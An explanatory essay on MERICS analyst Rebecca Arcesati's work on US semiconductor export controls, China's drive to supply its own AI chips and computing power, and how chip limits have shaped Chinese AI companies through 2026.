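# Rebecca Arcesati on semiconductors, export controls and China's drive for technological self-reliance

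## Who is Rebecca Arcesati, and what are the chip controls she writes about?

Rebecca Arcesati is an analyst of Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Much of her work concerns a dispute that sharpened in October 2022, when the United States began to withhold the most advanced artificial intelligence chips, and the machines that make them, from China. It does this through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government licence for it. China's answer is a policy of self-reliance, meaning an AI and chip industry that foreign governments cannot cut off. European companies sell to both sides, and Arcesati writes mainly for the European officials who must decide what to do about that.

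MERICS's *Experts* page lists Arcesati as head of programme, a post she shares with Antonia Hmaidi. According to her profile at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy, the programme is science, technology and innovation, and she works from the institute's Brussels office. She trained in politics rather than engineering, and has a master of laws in China studies from Peking University and an MA in international studies from Turin. Before MERICS, she helped Italian start-ups expand in China and worked as a research assistant in the China office of UN Women. Several of the institute's most detailed studies of chips, for example on Huawei's supply chain, list only Hmaidi or their colleague Wendy Chang as author, so they can't be taken as Arcesati's views.

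Her main texts on the subject, with dates and co-authors from MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page, are these:

- 14 September 2022: *Foreign collaboration continues in China's drive for technology self-reliance*
- 20 October 2022: *Industry, allies and partners face tough choices as US-China tech war escalates*, with Antonia Hmaidi
- 16 November 2023: *AI entanglements*, with Wendy Chang, Antonia Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap
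- 4 March 2024: *Export controls: China's long game to defend its tech advantage*
- 2 May 2024: *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*
- 6 June 2024: *To stand up to US pressure*, on Europe's need to know more about how China innovates
- 8 August 2024: *Keeping value chains at home*, with François Chimits and Antonia Hmaidi
- 28 October 2024: *Europe's economic security agenda needs far better techno-industrial intelligence*, with Tobias Gehrke
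- 18 December 2024: *China's AI future in a quest for geopolitical, computing and electric power*
- 22 July 2025: *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi
- 29 October 2025: *Avoiding a race to the bottom: How the EU can counter Chinese export controls*
- 26 February 2026: *China's next five-year bet on AI*
- 30 June 2026: *EU: Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology*
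- 23 July 2026: a contribution to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference

The July 2026 piece briefly discusses export controls, but only possible Chinese ones. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, and leaves open whether the motive would be safety or fear of leaking know-how.

Public money funded two of the most important texts here. The German Ministry for Research, Technology and Space funds the China Tech Observatory, the three-year MERICS project that produced the July 2025 report by Chang and colleagues. The EU's Horizon Europe programme supported the October 2025 comment, which includes the standard notice that its views are the author's and not the EU's. Both funders have a stake in European technology policy, so the research questions probably reflect European concerns, even if the conclusions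 do not.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations that train and run AI models. No country makes one from start to finish.

Engineers first design the chip, laying out its circuits with electronic design automation software. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence lead the market for this software, together with a Siemens business based in the United States. Nvidia, also American, is the leading designer of AI chips. Design requires talent more than capital, and China has several design firms, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. According to Chang and colleagues, these firms still depended in 2025 on Western design software and on the chip architecture of Arm, a Japanese-owned British company.

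The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Foundries label each generation of their technology with a process node, such as 7 nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. SMIC was the only Chinese foundry able to make 7-nanometre chips when the MERICS report appeared.

The chips a foundry can make depend on its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with ultraviolet light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can get to 7 nanometres if the foundry repeats the exposure several times. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML buys from German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. The Centre for European Reform's *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?* argues that China cannot simply build a substitute because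 it would have to recreate this whole supply chain at once.

A finished processor is of little use for large models without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. Packaging, the last step, joins the processor and its memory into one unit. China is strong in ordinary assembly and testing, but Chang and colleagues found that its plants would have to adapt to do the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

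A government that wants to stop China from having AI chips can therefore withhold the finished chips, or the software, foundry services, machines or memory needed to produce them. Huawei, for example, designed an AI server chip in 2018 and had TSMC manufacture it. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may sell controlled US technology only with a licence. The listing alone would not have applied to a Taiwanese factory. Washington then applied the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology. Because TSMC uses American tools and software, its chips can need a US licence even if they never pass through the United States, and Huawei lost its manufacturer.

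Arcesati and Hmaidi point out that Washington can enforce the rule only with the help of allied governments, and that ASML expected little effect from it in 2022 because its machines contained little US technology. Dutch licensing of those machines is separate from the rule. Chang and colleagues add that there were credible rumours at the end of 2024 that Huawei had obtained chips from TSMC despite the rule.

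### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls used to be narrow. Governments agreed by consensus on lists of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) and did not use the lists as leverage in negotiations, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the tightening of controls on advanced semiconductors to 2018.

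The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. They required licences to sell China GPUs and other chips that exceeded set levels of computing speed and chip-to-chip data exchange, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also covered the tools and software for making advanced chips, and restricted work by Americans, which led ASML to bar its American employees from working on Chinese projects. Foreign firms also needed a licence if they used US technology to make the restricted chips, or if they sold controlled technology to any of 28 Chinese companies already on the Entity List.

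Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China that exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap by replacing the data-exchange test with tests of total computing performance and performance per unit of area. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

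In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, controlled more types of manufacturing machine, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese makers of chip equipment. The target of the controls had moved from the chips China buys to the parts it needs to build its own. In January 2025 the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing for AI chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

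Chang and colleagues report that Nvidia sold more than a million H20 chips in China in 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, with a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant shows good reason. Three months later it assured Nvidia that sales could resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

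Arcesati attributes the softer line to Chinese pressure. In her account, Beijing used its dominance of the supply of critical raw materials in the spring of 2025 to force concessions on chip-design software, jet engines and certain AI chips. Nvidia had also been lobbying for access to the Chinese market for years, and she does not try to separate the two causes.

Something similar happened to a rule of September 2025 that extended controls to affiliates of listed companies. The Commerce Department suspended it that November, less than two weeks after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

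The largest release came in December 2025, when Trump approved sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's rated computing speed. A BIS rule put the approval into effect on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review under strict conditions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them.

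Few arrived at first. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne reports in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the obstacle was largely Chinese. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take limited deliveries under its own import licences, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. (Whether such sales keep China dependent on Nvidia is a dispute for later.)

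In its third quarter, from late July to late October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. On 17 November it announced that it was no longer shipping them. The US approval still stood, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Meanwhile, Washington had begun tightening its controls again. In April 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to American suppliers of Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry, restricting what they could ship to it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Hua Hong was reportedly in line to take over some production of Huawei's AI chips from SMIC.

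A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and use them over the internet without the chips entering China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

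The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster for a leading AI company. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

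The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

### What changed in October 2022

Arcesati and Hmaidi published their comment thirteen days after the October 2022 rules. Until then, they write, Washington had restricted particular technologies with clear military end-uses. American officials called this approach of tightly guarding a few technologies "small yard, high fence." To Arcesati and Hmaidi, the new rules seemed to abandon it. The aim was now to slow China down across whole fields by using its dependence on foreign AI chips, design software and manufacturing equipment. They quote the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as wanting to "maintain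 as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as AI. In their view, Washington was betting that the harm to American firms from lost sales would be smaller than the lasting damage to China's capacity to innovate, and it was willing to hurt commercial users if necessary.

Arcesati and Hmaidi report two reasons for the move. The first was evidence that chips sold to Chinese companies had helped China's surveillance projects and its military, including its nuclear and hypersonic weapons programmes. The second was military-civil fusion, Beijing's strategy of turning commercial AI to military use. If civilian buyers may pass on what they buy or learn, licensing sales according to the buyer offers little protection, which strengthens the case for blocking the whole category. Arcesati and Hmaidi state the military evidence in one sentence and don't discuss particular sales,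 so their comment is more useful for understanding Washington's reasoning than for judging how much military use there was.

They probably draw a little too sharp a line between the controls before and after October 2022. The 2019 measures had already hit Huawei, a company with an enormous civilian business, and the Congressional Research Service traces the intent to curb China's computing and AI applications to the controls since 2018. But CSIS agrees with their main point that in October 2022 export controls became a means of slowing China's AI development.

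The policy since then has been less consistent than the comment might have suggested. The US government licensed the H200 in return for a tariff, which it would hardly have done if it were set on freezing Chinese capabilities. The November 2026 rule also exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they do not pose the same security threat, so how a chip is used still matters. By October 2025 Arcesati had a different worry, that retaliation between Washington and Beijing was undermining export controls as a tool of national security.

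## How is China trying to supply its own AI chips and computing power, and how far has it got?

In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to build an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem across hardware and software. Three months later Chang and colleagues published an assessment of how close China was to having one. They divide the ecosystem into an AI stack of three layers: chips at the bottom, machine learning frameworks (the software libraries developers use to build and train models) in the middle, and models and the applications that use them at the top.

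Their main finding is that the Chinese state supports these layers very unequally. It puts most of the funding into chips and leaves the frameworks to large technology companies, mainly Baidu and Huawei. Model developers benefit from a protected home market and official encouragement of open-source software, but get little direct aid.

Chip factories need far more capital than software does, which explains part of this. Exposure to foreign governments explains much of the rest. Washington can block the sale of a chip or a lithography machine, but it can hardly do the same with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the leading frameworks, because their American developers published the code under permissive licences. Model developers needed the state least because they could learn from published papers and code, private investors were willing to fund them, and regulations on both sides kept the leading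 Western models out of China.

Local governments give start-ups vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of buying or renting computing power. Shenzhen, the most generous city, offers up to CNY 500 million a year across all companies. In January 2025 China also launched an AI investment fund of CNY 60 billion, though the chip industry gets far more.

### The money for chips

The main channel is the "Big Fund", which the government launched in 2014 to bring together its scattered chip programmes. The first phase ran until 2019 and invested CNY 139 billion across the supply chain. The second had CNY 204 billion for the parts of the chain where China was weakest, but both phases spent heavily on the factories that print circuits onto silicon. The government announced a third phase of CNY 340 billion in 2024.

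Chang and colleagues call the results mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chipmaker, collapsed, while the foundry SMIC and the memory maker YMTC became national leaders. China also missed its targets. Hmaidi writes in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) that the government wanted Chinese factories to supply 40 per cent of the chips used in the country by 2020, and in 2019 it raised the goal to 58 per cent. The actual share in 2020 was 16 per cent. That figure covers every kind of chip, so it is weak evidence about AI chips in particular, but it is a good reason not to use spending as a measure of output.

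The next round of chip subsidies may be larger than any phase of the Big Fund. In February 2026, before the National People's Congress had adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, Arcesati wrote that the government planned additional subsidies for semiconductor companies, with 3–5 and 7–10 nanometre processes as priorities. She cites a Bloomberg figure of up to CNY 500 billion. The full amount would equal nearly three-quarters of all three phases of the Big Fund combined.

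Private demand is also encouraging investment in chipmaking. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, found that China's investment in chip and circuit-board manufacturing rose sharply between January and July 2026, while its total investment fell. BOFIT thinks the data centres of large online retailers such as Alibaba probably explain the growth.

### Why SMIC is the bottleneck

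Chinese firms can design good AI chips, if not the very best, but manufacturing them is harder. In 2025 all the Chinese designers were competing for the same 7-nanometre production lines at SMIC. Chang and colleagues, citing Hmaidi's 2024 report, put Huawei's access at up to 70 per cent of SMIC's capacity, which is an upper limit rather than a measured share. Huawei has this position because it leads what they call the "national team" for chips. Its investment arm, Hubble, buys stakes in companies across the supply chain, often alongside a state-owned fund in Shenzhen. Chang and colleagues thought other designers were unlikely to become real competitors to Huawei and would have to look for niches.

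Huawei's chips show signs of the manufacturing problem. After losing TSMC as its manufacturer, Huawei redesigned its Ascend 910 for SMIC as the 910B, which performs better but has fewer processing cores on a larger die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Chang and colleagues think this points to limits in production. The later 910C combines two 910B dies in one package. This makes the chip more powerful, but each one uses two of SMIC's scarce dies and needs advanced packaging, in which China is weak.

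This part of the 2025 report has held up well. In July 2026, Liang and Li still considered manufacturing a more immediate constraint than design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter and was raising its prices (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). The company expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, 2026).

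SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8 per cent of it from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times. But revenue is a poor guide to how many AI processors SMIC makes. Its co-chief executive said the AI-related products that lifted sales above its forecast included power, specialty memory and controller chips, which AI servers need in addition to the processors that are in short supply.

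Memory was the other serious shortage in 2025. Chang and colleagues wrote that Chinese firms could not yet buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Huawei had reportedly stockpiled South Korean memory before the export controls took effect, and it was working with Tongfu Microelectronics on a Chinese version.

Huawei's current Ascend 950 series is its first to use memory of its own design, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). However, Huawei has given few details of production, and it recently raised the price of one version, the 950DT, by 60 per cent, citing a tight supply of components. It appears to have worked out how to design the memory, but probably still can't produce enough.

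CXMT, China's leading memory maker, had revenue of 118.71 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 613 per cent on the year, according to Zhang (2026) in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The company's chief executive credited greater capacity and higher prices during a general memory shortage. These could produce such growth without much HBM, so the results do not show how much HBM CXMT makes.

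### Software that keeps developers with Nvidia

A company that gets Huawei chips still has to make its models run on them. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and leaving it is expensive because it lets them move code easily between Nvidia chips and has ready-made solutions to common problems.

Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese designer, offers a compatibility layer so that customers can keep their CUDA code. The layer has to keep up with Nvidia's regular updates, and Chang and colleagues expect such layers will always be less efficient than software written for the chip. Huawei built its own alternative, CANN, but it was far from mature in 2025. Huawei's chips crashed often and at random, without recovering, and a model that ran on the 910B would need significant changes to run on a later Ascend chip. That is a weakness for a company that now plans a new generation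 every year, as *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes.

Huawei's chip division claims that the software barrier has come down over the past 18 months because leading AI laboratories now depend less on CUDA's special features. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Register, reports the claim. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim has some outside support, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released tools to make Ascend chips easier for others to use.

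Developers' habits are a similar obstacle for Chinese frameworks. Baidu's PaddlePaddle, which dates from 2016, found a fairly wide following in Chinese industry, but Huawei's MindSpore, made open source in 2020, did not. When Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, in April 2025, they got 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Search counts are a crude measure of use, but if anything this one should have favoured MindSpore, because Huawei develops it on Gitee. Huawei also supports PyTorch. It joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and writes extensions that let PyTorch run on Ascend chips.

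The government supports home-grown frameworks such as MindSpore anyway. According to *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (Arcesati, 2024), this is because Chinese officials and engineers have long worried that Washington might extend export controls to open-source software. Arcesati considers this unlikely, so MindSpore would be a form of insurance against it.

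### One million Nvidia chips against 200,000 from Huawei

Chang and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that China still relied on foreign AI chips. Their main evidence was that Nvidia had sold more than 1 million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei had sold only 200,000 AI chips despite its lower prices. Their source for these figures is a Reuters article from May 2024, so they cannot be full-year counts and are probably forecasts. Even if the figures are roughly right, the comparison depends heavily on the unit used.

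By number of chips, Nvidia led five to one, and Huawei had about 17 per cent of the two companies' combined sales. Computing power gives a different picture. The H20's published rating is 148 teraflops, or trillion calculations a second, for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. Chang and colleagues put the 910B roughly level, on paper, with Nvidia's A100, which has a rating of 312 teraflops. Suppose that all of Huawei's chips were 910Bs:

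- Nvidia: 1,000,000 × 148 teraflops = 148 exaflops (an exaflop is a million teraflops)
- Huawei: 200,000 × 312 teraflops = 62.4 exaflops

Nvidia's lead shrinks to about 2.4 to one, and Huawei's share rises to 30 per cent, because Nvidia had weakened the H20 for export.

The second comparison probably makes Huawei look stronger than it was. To produce each new word of an answer, a processor has to read a model's parameters from memory, and this often limits its speed. The 2023 export limits capped calculation but not memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than its banned H100 had. This made the H20 much better for inference (running a finished model) than its rating suggests. Training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and one that crashes can hold up the others. Nvidia had an advantage here too because its chips were far easier to connect. In early 2025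 DeepSeek considered even the 910C inadequate for training.

Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by linking many of them into one large system. This takes more electricity, which is cheap in China. Huawei's SuperPod design will soon connect up to 100,000 Ascend chips, according to The Straits Times.

Nvidia has since lost its lead in China, so the 2025 report is out of date on this point. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025. It expects Nvidia's share to fall to 8 per cent in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to 50 per cent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Hmaidi says in the same article that Huawei now leads.

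The research firm TrendForce forecasts a slower decline in foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market, from 34 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). It expects the share of suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon to rise to 56 per cent, with chips designed by Chinese internet companies making up the rest. Both forecasts date from June, before Beijing let in some H200s, so Nvidia's share may end the year somewhat higher than predicted.

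Huawei's chips have also improved. Analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, nearly as many chips as Huawei supposedly sold in all of 2024. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run them. This fits the "mix-and-match strategy" that Arcesati saw emerging in February 2026, in which Beijing allows controlled use of foreign chips for advanced tasks while Huawei gradually catches up. Huawei's Eric Xu admits that the company cannot make enough chips for customers in China, let alone for a serious push abroad, according to ServerNews.

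### Pooling the chips China already has

The shortage was already affecting Chinese companies in 2024, when the video platform Kuaishou had to limit how many people could use one of its AI services (Fortune 2024). Arcesati's brief of the same year is about a government effort to get more out of existing chips, an alternative to building new ones that she considers an important and neglected part of China's self-reliance.

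The largest project is the National Integrated Computing Power Network, which China's economic planning agency launched in 2021. It links data centres in the big cities, where demand is highest, with new ones in inland provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap. An important part of it is the China Computing Net (C2NET), which is meant to join AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers into one grid and distribute their capacity like a public utility. Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, leads C2NET with Huawei. The lab's director, Gao Wen, predicts that computing power "will be like today's electricity", with users paying for it online and not caring where it comes from.

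The grid is useful against export controls because it can combine different kinds of chips, including Chinese ones and American ones that companies bought before the rules changed. Combining them is hard because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so a slow chip or connection can leave the rest idle. Peng Cheng Lab and Baidu developed a technique for training one model across several computing clusters, and the lab's infrastructure helped Huawei train its PanGu language models on Ascend 910 processors. Chang and colleagues mention a similar technique from Alibaba for training a single model on a mix of foreign and Chinese chips.

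Arcesati treats Peng Cheng Lab as an example of the "whole-of-nation" approach, in which the state picks a technological goal and brings companies, laboratories and universities together to reach it. The approach is modelled on China's nuclear weapons and satellite programme under Mao. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and political adviser, invoked that programme in 2024 when he complained that too many competing AI models had spread the country's computing power too thinly. In practice the state organises more than it commands. In July 2023 it chose six companies, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, to develop national standards for large language models under the Shanghai AI Lab. Under a partnership plan, the city of Beijing expects capable firms to share computing power and technology with others.

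Arcesati doubts that this will work smoothly. Companies may not want to help their competitors, and state direction is in tension with market-driven innovation. She also warned that infighting between government bodies could lead to fragmented and wasteful investment, as it had in earlier infrastructure projects. More than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023, and the head of the National Data Administration cautioned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction.

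A year later there was evidence for her concern about waste. Chang and colleagues, citing *MIT Technology Review*, report that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources stood unused, and they blame hype among companies and local governments. A data centre with weak chips, poor connections or no local customers is of little use to a developer who needs thousands of good chips in one place, which probably explains why China had idle centres and too few chips at the same time. A national grid ought to reduce this mismatch, so the idle capacity also suggests that the network was not yet working as intended in early 2025. The 80 per cent figure is an upper estimate and does not show how much of the idle equipment was any good.

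### State telecoms companies join in

Arcesati also worries about waste by China's three state-owned telecoms operators, which began to develop their own AI models as the market for 5G equipment became saturated. In *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*, a MERICS note from September 2024, she comments that these models "could hamper the efficient use of the limited computing power available." The note puts spending on servers and on offering models as a service at more than CNY 10 billion each for China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. One of China Mobile's 12 computing centres had nearly 4,000 AI processors, a third of them Chinese. MERICS also doubts that the operators can compete without private partners, because their cloud services have mainly served government bodies and state-owned firms.

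State operators are also reliable customers for Chinese chips that private companies would rather avoid. China Telecom has trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on domestic chips, according to The Digital Insider, and it works with both Huawei and Cambricon. So large training runs on Chinese hardware are possible, and Chang and colleagues may have been a little too sweeping in calling Huawei's chips especially unsuitable for them. But a model's size is not a measure of its quality, and we still don't know whether someone else would have made better use of the chips, as Arcesati asks.

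MLex reports that China Mobile plans to go further, with a network of 100,000 AI processors by 2028, all of them Chinese, providing more than 100 exaflops of computing power. Its own AI centres had 29.2 exaflops at the end of 2024. The plan works out at about 1,000 teraflops per processor. If China Mobile is counting 16-bit calculations, that is over three times the rating of the 910B, so it will need much newer chips, which SMIC's other customers also want.

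## What does she say limits on compute do to China's AI?

When the United States imposed its October 2022 controls, Arcesati and Hmaidi predicted a "heavy blow" to China's chip industry. They added that, in the longer term, the controls might also strengthen China's efforts to build its own semiconductor supply chain. Chinese suppliers would be unable to compete with the global leaders at first, but Beijing had shown before that it would pay a high price for self-sufficiency. Because China is an important market for many chip companies outside the United States, the world could end up with two separate chip ecosystems.

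They gave no dates or quantities, so the forecast is hard to refute. Four years later, the damage looks narrower than they expected. It fell mainly on advanced manufacturing. SMIC still cannot make enough 7-nanometre chips, but its total sales are at a record. The push towards self-reliance is easier to see. Huawei now leads the Chinese market for AI chips, and Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a study that found the controls helped China fix weak points in its supply chain. But the Big Fund dates from 2014, eight years before the controls, so some of this would have happened anyway. The split into two ecosystems is only partial, since Chinese developers still use American frameworks and train largely on Nvidia chips.

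The 2022 comment is about the chip industry. In their July 2025 report, Arcesati, Chang and Hmaidi examine the companies that build AI models and find that the controls had constrained them without cutting them off.

### How Chinese companies still get American chips

Chang and colleagues describe three ways around the controls. Companies use chips they stockpiled before a rule took effect, they rent chips through cloud providers, and some obtain smuggled chips.

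The start-up DeepSeek is the best-known case. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed about as well as far more expensive ones. DeepSeek said it had needed only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a number its technical report gives for V3, the model from which it developed R1. The H800 was a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. Washington did not ban its sale there until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought all 2,048 legally. It reportedly also had access to 10,000 A100s. Others think it had many more Nvidia chips, and some members of Congress began to investigate possible smuggling.

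DeepSeek also combined several known techniques to get by with less computing power. A mixture-of-experts design, for example, uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each word. DeepSeek also used a shorter number format in training and wrote its own scheme for passing data between chips, which addressed the H800's handicap of slow data exchange. R1 is therefore evidence that chips got through the controls and that a shortage can lead to better engineering, but it doesn't tell us much about how a Chinese developer would do if the supply stopped.

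Chinese firms could legally rent chips abroad until 19 November 2026. The analyst Sigrid Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Before the new US rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

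The rule had effects within days. Tencent said that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was going to serve ByteDance. Companies have little reason to give investors such bad news unless they believe it. The heavy blow forecast in 2022 may therefore be reaching China's model developers only now.

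Smuggling is harder to measure. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

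Senators asked him in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspections in which, Huang said, Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes. The Commerce Department did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of where US controls may go next.

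*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so this would be about a million H100s, or fewer of the newer models, which use more power.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Servers that pass legally through Malaysia add to this gap, because Taiwan counts a shipment by its first destination and China counts it by where the goods were made. Prices are better evidence. Servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. Some could still contain chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell,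 and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate relies partly on private data, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

### Serving users and the turn to applications

The shortage was more visible when Chinese companies ran R1 for the public than when DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek lacked the infrastructure to serve everyone who wanted the model, but because R1 is open-weight, any cloud company could offer it. In February 2025 SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking project, tested 18 free and paid web platforms that offered R1 and found that answers were slow and that many were cut off or never arrived.

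Two American companies, Perplexity and together.ai, performed best. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of how much good chips matter for running a model. ByteDance's VolcEngine did best among the Chinese hosts. The American companies were missing from a follow-up test in March.

The test can't separate a lack of chips from other causes. It took place only weeks after R1's release, when demand was unusually high, and a platform with plenty of chips could still have failed because of poor software or too many free users. The American hosts probably also had fewer Chinese users to serve.

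China has since found the capacity to run far more AI. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) cites an official figure of about 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day for Chinese models in March 2026, up from around 100 billion at the start of 2024. But supply is still tight. Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

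The shortage has also affected what Chinese companies choose to build. After R1 came out, the start-up 01.AI stopped training new models and began selling services based on DeepSeek's. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company could not afford to develop giant models. Baichuan, another start-up, moved into medical AI. Zhou Hongyi, head of the software company Qihoo 360, suggested that Chinese firms with limited resources use smaller models and their own data. Chang and colleagues expected fewer companies to build large models and an "explosion of applications" based on the winners.

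They attribute this only partly to chips. Chinese companies have traditionally been good at building on existing inventions, and the government has promoted AI in manufacturing and other industries since 2024. Lee's remark suggests that money was a problem too. The controls probably sped up a change that was already under way. The November 2026 rule may push that change further, because start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which still develop their own models, might now have to rent computing power from their larger Chinese rivals.

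Beijing's AI Plus plan, released in August 2025, calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Arcesati considers these figures aspirational, meant to show officials and companies where to direct their efforts. She thinks widespread use of AI matters only if it leads to lasting productivity gains, and suggests that higher productivity per worker in each industry would be a better measure of success than the number of robots in use.

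By that standard, 140 trillion tokens a day does not prove success either. Arcesati noted in February 2026 that many Chinese AI companies were struggling to make a profit, and in August BOFIT still described the industry's profitability as weak.

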